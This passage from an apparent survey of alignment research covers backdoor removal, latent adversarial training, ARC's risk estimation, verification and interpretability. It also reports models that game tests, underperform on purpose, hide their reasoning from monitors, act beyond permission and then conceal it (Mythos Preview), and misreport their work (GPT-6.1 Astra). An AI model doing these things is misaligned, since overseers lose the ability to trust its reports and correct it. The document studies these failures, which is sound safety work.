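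One objection to drawing conclusions about deceptive agents from such experiments is that the researchers planted the behaviour. The experiments show that safety training may fail to remove such behaviour once it is there, but not how often ordinary training would produce anything like it. The planted behaviour might also be unusually hard to remove because the researchers trained for it directly, or unusually easy because the model has no goal of its own to protect. But a developer who relies on safety training to remove deceptive behaviour needs it to work however the behaviour arose, so the experiments still count against relying on it.

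### Perturbing the network from inside

In 2018 Christiano had suggested letting the adversary alter part of the agent's internal computation, so that it would not need to find the trigger. Latent adversarial training does this in a simple form. A network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Let f be the early layers and g the later ones, so that the network's output on input x is g(f(x)). Let y be the correct output, L the loss and δ a change of size at most ε. Ordinary adversarial training adjusts the network to reduce

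max over δ of L( g(f(x + δ)), y ),

averaged over the training examples. The latent version moves the change inside:

max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ).

Suppose a network misbehaves whenever one internal signal rises above 5. Ordinary text keeps the signal between 0 and 1, and only a secret phrase raises it to 8. An adversary who edits the text has to find the phrase, but a latent adversary can expose the behaviour by adding 6 to the signal directly, provided that ε, the limit on the size of the change, allows it. If ε is 3, the adversary never reaches the failure. If ε is 1,000, the adversary can scramble the network's state so badly that a benign network fails too.

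This example also shows why the method gives no guarantee. Christiano's dual argument needs a strengthened adversary that can produce every internal state that a real input can. A latent adversary can produce some states that no real input could, but the limit on the size of δ keeps it close to the states produced by the training examples. A dangerous input may produce a state further away. The search for the worst δ is also approximate, so it can miss failures within the limit.

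In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method helps with failures that developers have not anticipated. They planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, retrained it on clean images in several ways, and tested it on the backdoors and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Making a classifier more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images, so they compared the whole range of trade-offs that each method achieved. On their summary measure, latent training brought a 68 per cent greater improvement than ordinary adversarial training, both against the new attacks and against the four backdoors triggered by a patch of pixels. Against the four backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image, the improvement was only 1.5 per cent greater. Most runs of ordinary adversarial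 training made the classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks.

The gains in language were smaller. On Redwood's injury data, latent training beat ordinary adversarial training by about 1 per cent, with the same type of classifier that Redwood had used. Casper and colleagues also planted eight backdoors in a chat model with 7 billion parameters and retrained it on two different datasets. Latent training removed the same backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset but worse with the other.

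In some runs with the chat model, retraining strengthened the backdoors, both with the two forms of adversarial training and even with random changes to the activations. The researchers could see this because they knew the triggers, but a developer who did not would have no direct way to tell a run that removed a backdoor from one that strengthened it. Latent training was also less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, and the researchers found no principled way to choose ε.

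*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) later developed a targeted version of the method. The training data pair each prompt with a harmless answer and a harmful one. The adversary changes the model's activations to push it towards the harmful answer, and the model learns to give the harmless answer anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that this directs the changes at particular harmful behaviours instead of at any error.

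Targeting is useful when an overseer can recognise a terrible action but cannot find the input that leads to it. Developers need examples of the harmful behaviour, but not of its trigger, so targeting offers less protection against an agent whose plan nobody thought to include in those examples.

### Model size, training and thinking time

All these experiments used models far smaller than today's largest, so they leave open whether scale would solve the problem. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested this on classification tasks with several families of language models. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took so much more compute that they gained less robustness for the same total compute.

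The study also compared how fast attack and defence improve as both sides use more compute. To keep the same success rate, the attacker's compute must grow in proportion to the defender's compute raised to some power s. If s is 1, the two sides stay level when both double their compute. A lower value favours the attacker. At 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much compute only forces the attacker to use twice as much. The measured value was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker had the advantage. But s tended to rise with model size, and if that trend continued, very large models with adversarial training would eventually favour the defence. This prediction extrapolates beyond the models in the study, which were tested on tasks like spotting spam.

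Researchers have since studied a less expensive defence, which is to give reasoning models more time to work through a problem in text before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Longer reasoning made a variety of attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, without any adversarial training for those tasks. Important exceptions included settings where longer reasoning did not help and new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

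Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller models whose parameters are public. But when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of reasoning has more steps that might go wrong, though if only the final answer counts, the model can still correct itself before giving it.

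The benefit of extra thinking also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking improves robustness more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most, and differences in model size did not explain the result. Even light additional training on attacked data could make later thinking more effective. If this is right, extra thinking can supplement adversarial training but cannot replace it. It should also help least with inputs unlike anything in training, which a worst-case guarantee has to cover.

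Extra search similarly reduced KataGo's losses to the first ring adversary. In both cases the system was already pursuing the intended goal, and more computation made it harder to mislead. An agent with an unintended goal could use the extra computation to pursue that goal more competently. Better resistance to outside attackers is therefore weak evidence that an agent is benign. Researchers have to study separately whether training removes an agent's own tendency to scheme, because an agent that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

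## 2022 to 2026: bounding rare failures by explaining the network

Developers cannot use tests to estimate how often an agent fails if it behaves well only during tests. ARC wants to use the structure of the agent's network to calculate how often it would cause a catastrophe, much as an engineer estimates a bridge's chance of collapse from its design. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) presents methods that do not require running the network on particular inputs, so nobody would have to find an input that triggers the failure. This work is the main continuation of Christiano's 2018 search for worst-case methods.

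### Multiplying small probabilities

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a detector calls an output catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, and each condition holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A developer relying on random tests would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one such case, but measuring each condition separately would take only about three million runs.

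Now suppose someone studying the network finds that one internal signal drives the first two conditions, so that the second holds half the time when the first does. The estimate rises by a factor of half a million, to 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻¹³, and another discovery could change it again.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study this kind of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, they estimate E[XY] as E[X] · E[Y] by default, and revise the estimate when someone points out a connection. Mathematicians already do this informally. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, so a first guess is that x and x + 2 are both prime for about N/(ln N)² values of x up to N. One correction is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, so it is more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the guess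 by about 30 per cent. The argument gives good reason to expect infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved that there are.

The same method predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. That is wrong, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The prediction didn't allow for the chance of an overlooked connection between the two numbers. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe has the same weakness, because the parts of a malign agent might be connected in a way that nobody has noticed.

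Christiano and his co-authors want a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It always gives a number, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. They list six desired properties, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and they knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect that a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if its estimates were predictably too low, it should already have raised them.

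### Predicting rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimates on transformers with one, two or four layers. They defined an exact distribution of input texts, picked a target token (a word or part of a word), and used each method to estimate how often the model would rank that token as the most likely to come next. The true frequencies, which they measured with more than four billion runs of the model, lay between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each method only enough computing power for about 65,000 runs.

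They compared two types of method. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than ordinary sampling would. An input that turns up once in a billion ordinary draws but once in 100 draws during the search counts as only a ten-millionth of a hit. One version used gradients to choose each token separately, and another moved through possible inputs in a random walk.

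Activation extrapolation records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to activity not seen in those runs. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A second version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into a part that pushes towards the target and a remainder. It then pairs each first part with every remainder, so 65,000 runs yield more than four billion combinations. Pairing them this way assumes that the two parts are independent, which makes the method a small heuristic argument.

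Both types beat plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. This disappointed ARC, because importance sampling works only if the search can find inputs that produce the failure. The search could not find such inputs for the agent that waits for the factors of RSA-2048.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that ranking. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule cannot handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu use a rule that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

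They also propose a new estimator that works on activations and calculates a rare event's probability in stages. If one in ten activations passes the first of nine thresholds, and one in ten of those remaining passes each subsequent threshold, the event has a probability of one in a billion. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly matched it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer for catastrophes, but a tendency to do so on small models does not establish an upper bound.

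In these experiments, only the input is random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a deployed model's outputs are also partly random. With billions of queries a day, some prompts that look safe in testing will eventually produce a harmful answer.

### From an estimate to a training signal

ARC wants to use such estimates in adversarial training. Let M be the agent and let C be a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D to make

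E[ C(M(x)) ], with x drawn from D,

as large as possible, while the developers train M to make it small. If D always contains a single input, this is ordinary adversarial training. A broader D makes the attacker's job easier, because it only has to find a region where failure is more likely than usual.

Suppose the developers can do 10,000 runs on D. Random sampling will probably find no failures whether the true failure probability is one in a million or one in a trillion, so the estimate will be zero and training will have nothing to reduce. An estimator that could distinguish these probabilities would provide a training signal even if the agent never failed in a test. It would produce the estimate that Hubinger left to an amplified overseer.

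ARC also needs the estimate to stay accurate while developers train against it. In a 2026 account of ARC's plans, one of its researchers argues that the estimator must therefore follow the whole training run and record each new structure as it forms, because that history might reveal what is obfuscated in the finished network.

### Looking for an unusual mechanism

Christiano described ARC's second use for explanations in 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In the example of the diamond in the vault, developers would collect many cases in which they are sure that nobody tampered with the cameras, and build an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond in those cases. After deployment, they would raise an alarm whenever the cameras show a diamond but that explanation doesn't account for it.

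Low probability estimation is used before deployment to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over a whole input distribution, and it requires a detector for catastrophes, whereas anomaly detection is applied to each input as it arrives and requires only trusted examples. Checking inputs as they arrive gives the defender the same advantage as in the backdoor-defence game. The defender doesn't have to factor RSA-2048 in advance and only has to flag the factors when they appear.

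"The usual explanation" is hard to define, however. David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, illustrates this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) with a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm. This never happened in the trusted examples, so a strict detector raises a false alarm. A looser detector might accept a betrayal, because an agent that behaved well in training in order to gain power could later attack its overseers for the same reason.

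ARC considered detecting tampering by deleting half of the AI's actions from its plan, because tampering often fails when only half done. If the AI planned to fake the pictures from two cameras, one camera may then show a diamond and the other an empty vault. If the plan was honest, the deletion may lose the diamond, but the cameras should still agree. In Matolcsi's counterexample, a robber attacks both cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's honest defence also makes the cameras disagree.

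According to the ARC researcher, by 2026 the group had mostly set this part of the programme aside while it worked on explaining why models perform well at all, and nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### A former insider's doubts

Matolcsi was very sceptical of ARC's larger plan by the time he left. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argued that much of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so any explanation has to take this pairing as a brute fact. But if the method accepts brute facts too easily, it could accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to", and a deceptive agent would pass.

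Explaining too much is also a problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned a theory that connects the two. An algorithm that earned credit for connecting them could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never reach the deception. Matolcsi thought ARC had no good way to direct the algorithm to the facts that matter.

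Matolcsi's essay *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) applies the problem to the estimates themselves. Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each trait appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. The probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹² if the traits are independent, but one in 5,000 if they always occur together. The correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so it can't be found by analyzing the network. ARC replied that the estimator needs only as much information about such correlations as the model contains, but Matolcsi never understood what that meant in practice.

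Matolcsi also returned to the RSA-2048 example. If an attacker builds a distribution of inputs by guessing primes of the right size, the correct factor appears with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so even a perfect estimate of the danger would be too small to influence training. Hubinger's overseer could avoid this by reasoning about "an input that contains the factors", but ARC's estimator needs a distribution that somebody can construct. Matolcsi wrote that ARC acknowledged the problem and that he knew of no proposed solution. His former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and he gave it a much lower one.

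In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC no longer planned to accept any fact about a purely computational system without explanation. If a chess program wins far less often after losing its queen, the estimator should be able to derive this from the program and its opponent. Only facts about the outside data, such as which name follows "Barack", would have to come from observation, and these should be simple. "The model always behaves nicely" would not qualify as such a fact, because it is about as complicated as the model.

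ARC also now hoped to find one explanation of the whole model instead of choosing which facts to explain. The explanation would have roughly as many parameters as the model, and the estimator would work out unimportant details when needed. This answers Matolcsi's complaint about vagueness, because the new claim is bolder and easier to refute by experiment. But it also makes the task harder, and the reply did not offer a way to handle RSA-2048.

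### Matching random sampling

ARC's present goal is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that calculation from a network's structure can do at least as well as random testing with the same amount of computing. Suppose a budget allows 1/ε² runs of a network. Random sampling then estimates the network's average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture is that a suitable estimator, given a short explanation of the network, can achieve

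(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · variance,

averaged over a range of related questions, in about the same time.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that an estimate must never rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Ordinary sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 observed outputs as 1 and keeps the structural estimate of 0 for the rest. This caution suits an agent that may behave well only on the inputs people check.

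Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to reveal a rare catastrophe. If the true probability is one in a billion and the budget is 10,000 runs, the formula allows a squared error of about 10⁻¹³. An estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, well within that limit. The Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones. The programme's usefulness for safety depends on that improvement over sampling.

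The first successes involve networks and other mathematical objects with random parameters. In 2025 ARC found a method that competes with sampling at estimating how much of a sphere satisfies a list of random conditions. By 2026 it had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a randomly initialised multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and more complicated correlations layer by layer. ARC and the company AIcrowd then launched a public contest to improve on it.

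An outside critique, *ARC's research agenda*, calls the work on random perceptrons the programme's one concrete result. ARC has made less progress on trained networks. By 2025 it had made partial progress on a network with two layers of parameters, only the second of which was trained. ARC's 2026 account says the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. Its author thinks continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

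### Proofs about very small transformers

A formal proof would remove the risk of an overlooked correlation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how far understanding a network can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest number in a short list. The main models had fewer than 10,000 parameters and received four numbers, each with 64 possible values.

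There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run the model on all of them. Checking every list is the longest proof, and it gives the exact accuracy, about 99.9 per cent. The researchers then found that a model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, so a proof can use how strongly the model attends to each number instead of going through every list. This led to a proof that guaranteed an accuracy of about 95 per cent, and whose length grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs guaranteed roughly 80 per cent at best, and some guaranteed far less.

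Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. That supports the hope that interpretability can help with verification. But these proofs bound accuracy averaged over all input lists, so they give only an average-case guarantee.

Gross and colleagues identified the accumulation of small, patternless errors as the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which can change a score by 0.001 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which gives a total error of 10. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.1. A heuristic argument can use the smaller figure until someone finds a correlation. ARC accepts the risk of missing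 a correlation to avoid bounds too loose to be useful, but in a malign agent the small effects might systematically push the same way.

### Proving things about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David "davidad" Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different use of proof, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

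For example, developers could model how insulin affects blood sugar, specify the range a patient's blood sugar must stay in, and prove that a controller's doses keep it in that range for every patient the model covers. The proof need not explain why the controller chose a dose. Such a guarantee could even constrain a malign system, as long as the system cannot act outside what the verifier checks.

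Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can get the model and the specification needed for a proof about the threats that matter. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate and someone has measured the starting conditions. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful to people, researchers would need a precise definition of harm and a model of human biology far more detailed than any that exists. Dickson did not expect advanced AI to remove these difficulties soon.

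Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that the approach does not need a complete model of the world. Developers can begin with limited applications, use models that allow for their own uncertainty, and have AI systems help build those models. This reply is good for insulin pumps or power grids, where engineers already work with simplified models and safety margins, but much weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. A model that allowed for every way those people might react would rule out almost any useful conversation, and one that allowed for fewer reactions could omit the one that leads to a catastrophe.

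### How much can interpretability promise?

An algorithm would use ARC's explanations, and people might never understand them. Most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people can use. In 2025, two prominent figures disagreed about how reliable this kind of interpretability could become.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped for something like a brain scan for AI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* he set the goal that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", including tendencies to lie or seek power. He described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several of the teams investigating it found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. He worried that AI systems might become extremely powerful before the tools were ready.

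Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, in effect replied a few weeks later with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current tools capture only part of what a network computes and introduce errors, and that large networks may contain too many small mechanisms for anyone to check, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He did not think behavioural tests could give high reliability either. He recommended interpretability as one of several layers of defence, since an imperfect look inside a model can still catch what other methods miss.

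Amodei's goal and Nanda's doubts are less opposed than the titles suggest. A tool that detects most problems could keep many bad agents out of use, but a worst-case guarantee must also cover the problems the tool misses. Neither man claimed that interpretability was close to providing such a guarantee.

*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, mostly supports Nanda. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and each trained not to admit to it. The researchers gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. Tools that inspect a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only question the model in varied ways. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator.

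The benchmark gives an advantage to methods that question the model, because its hidden behaviours can show up in ordinary conversation, unlike the RSA-2048 agent's. ARC's estimator for random networks is better evidence that the goal of Amodei's essay is achievable. It shows that analysing a network's parameters can work better than running the network many times, though nobody has yet shown this for a trained language model.

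## 2024 to 2026: do models stay benign as they grow more capable?

Nobody can yet calculate from a large language model's parameters how often it would turn on its overseers, so developers judge new models mainly by testing their behaviour. In a 2025 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identified the central weakness of such tests. A powerful AI has to reject every option that would let it cause a catastrophe, but developers cannot test this with a real option, because nobody could undo the result if the AI took it. Developers therefore train and test on safe inputs and need the good behaviour to extend to dangerous ones on the first attempt. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

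He does not consider the problem hopeless in itself. He could be confident that his best friend would not kill him even if the friend had never had the chance, and engineers sometimes succeed at the first critical attempt, as with the moon landing. The AI also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, which is a weaker demand than behaving well on every possible input. An agent that waits to see the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving would meet this demand if it never saw them. But developers can't list in advance what a widely used agent will meet, so they still need a reason to trust it on inputs they have not seen.

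As models grow more capable, developers can test them safely in fewer situations. A long conversation with a tester is harmless if the AI cannot manipulate people, and an ordinary server is safe if the AI cannot break out of it. Suppose today's model could do serious harm in 10 of 1,000 test situations, and its successor could do so in 600. Only 400 would be safe for testing the successor, and good behaviour in those would be limited evidence of how it would behave in the other 600. Developers can slow this loss by restricting what the AI can do, but the restrictions have to improve as fast as the AI does.

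Carlsmith regards faked good behaviour as the hardest part. Accidentally rewarding some cheating does not necessarily produce an AI that would seize power, but an AI that behaves well only to gain access to dangerous options will use them once it has them. But researchers can run a vast number of controlled experiments on an AI, which they could never do with a person. Carlsmith thinks people might fairly soon have better grounds for trusting a roughly human-level AI to refuse world domination than for trusting a human to do so.

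### Fewer covert actions, more recognition of tests

Developers can test a model by staging an opportunity to misbehave, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only because it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). The researchers tried to train two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme (secretly pursue unapproved goals). They taught the models written principles against deception and trained them to reason about those principles before acting.

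They measured the result by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. On tests unlike the training examples, the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. This is still an average-case result, since a rate of 0.4 per cent means 4,000 covert actions in a million similar situations. The tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

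The trained models also showed more evaluation awareness. They wrote more often in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it answers, that they were probably being tested. This could lower the measured rate of covert action without making a model any more benign. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20 per cent of the tests, its measured rate is 8.2 per cent. If it recognises 80 per cent, the rate drops to 2.8 per cent, although its behaviour in each kind of situation is unchanged.

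To separate the two effects, Schoen and colleagues altered the model's chain of thought and let it continue from there. The model took covert actions less often when the altered reasoning recognised a test, and more often when it did not. This is causal evidence, because the situation stayed the same while the reasoning changed. They concluded that awareness might account for part of the improvement.

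Test recognition would have to be very widespread to account for the whole drop in covert actions. Suppose the training changed only how often o3 recognised a test. Recognition reduces covert actions, so before training, o3's rate of covert actions in tests it did not recognise must have been at least its overall rate of 13 per cent. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4 per cent, the trained model would have to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests. The chain of thought cannot completely rule this out, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

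Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during a separate training run that focused on capabilities. That run did not train the model against scheming, so awareness can grow as a side effect of making a model more capable. This supports the claim that developers lose some of their means of checking whether a model is benign as it grows more capable, but it does not show that the model becomes less benign.

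### When the reasoning stops being informative

The experiment depended on reading the models' reasoning, as does much of developers' monitoring. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, showed how training can make that reasoning unreliable as evidence. A model learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. It often wrote down its intention to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the reasoning. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model eventually learned to leave out the intention and kept cheating.

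This is an experimental version of Christiano's 2018 warning about training away the failures people can see. It does not show that every penalty teaches a model to hide its cheating, since under light pressure a model may stop cheating. The researchers could detect the hidden cheating because they knew which shortcuts the tests allowed. A developer who sees only that suspicious reasoning has disappeared can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or is hiding it.

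Developers can avoid this pressure by keeping the chain of thought out of the training signal, as OpenAI now recommends. Reasoning can still become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra controls what appears in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Under adversarial testing, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the overall change in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

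These findings mostly concern what Astra can do when testers push it to evade monitoring, not whether it is inclined to do so. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But an overseer who relies on a model being unable to evade monitoring needs another source of assurance once the model gains that ability.

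Some outside experts worried more about Astra's successors. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers of a network repeatedly and so can do more of its computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI developments, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

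Interpretability tools can sometimes reveal what a model's written output leaves out. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something it was not supposed to touch, then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that internal signals associated with concealment were active during the incident, and that a tool that translates such signals into words described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic called such cover-ups extremely rare, and the final model seems to behave better. The tools helped with an incident that researchers were already examining, which is easier than finding every such incident.

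### Lower rates and higher stakes

Some of the developers' own measurements show newer models misbehaving less often than earlier ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if capability steadily eroded benignness. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra also did better on tests of respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it called the model its best-aligned to date.

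The results for Astra come from the same overview that reports weaker monitorability. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning will miss more misbehaviour when the model reveals less of that reasoning, so part of the fall in flags could reflect poorer detection. Poorer detection probably does not explain the whole fall, because an unauthorised action usually leaves a record even if the model never mentions it. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, and people elsewhere may put a model in quite different situations.

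A model that misbehaves less often can still pose more risk. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably posed more alignment-related risk than any model it had released before, and compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who leads climbers into more dangerous places than a novice would. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but carries out ten times as many tasks, it causes five times as many incidents. The average incident may also do more harm, because people give capable models more important work and supervise them less closely.

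The trend is also uneven, since a developer trying to improve a model can make it less aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withdrew it before release after internal tests found problems with its alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

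### AI systems that repair other models

Christiano's inductive argument requires each generation of overseers to keep the next generation benign. The nearest test so far came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking, flattering agreement with users, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

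Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each one read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other researchers could see it. They could not see the test questions or train the target on answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

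(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The automated researchers tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which rewarded methods that worked on every benchmark. A method that achieved half of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of a third but a geometric mean of zero.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method outperformed the original model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and on nearly all of the longer simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as an independent check. Training against a single benchmark did not generalise this way.

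The methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on the seven failures for which people submitted ideas. That comparison favours the machines, because people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the automated score was the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from made no measurable difference, which is the more interesting result for amplification.

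In these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. An overseer in Christiano's scheme has to deal with a successor that may be more capable than itself, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general capability index, and its target scored 158. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, of around 2,400 examples, brought the target's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

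This is evidence that a slightly weaker model can help align a slightly stronger one. It covers only one round, with a gap of two points, and the early Opus had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also had an audit that listed which behaviours to reduce, whereas the inductive argument requires the overseer to find its successor's faults itself, including ones nobody has named. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rare or unknown failure leaves the automated researchers with nothing to improve, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

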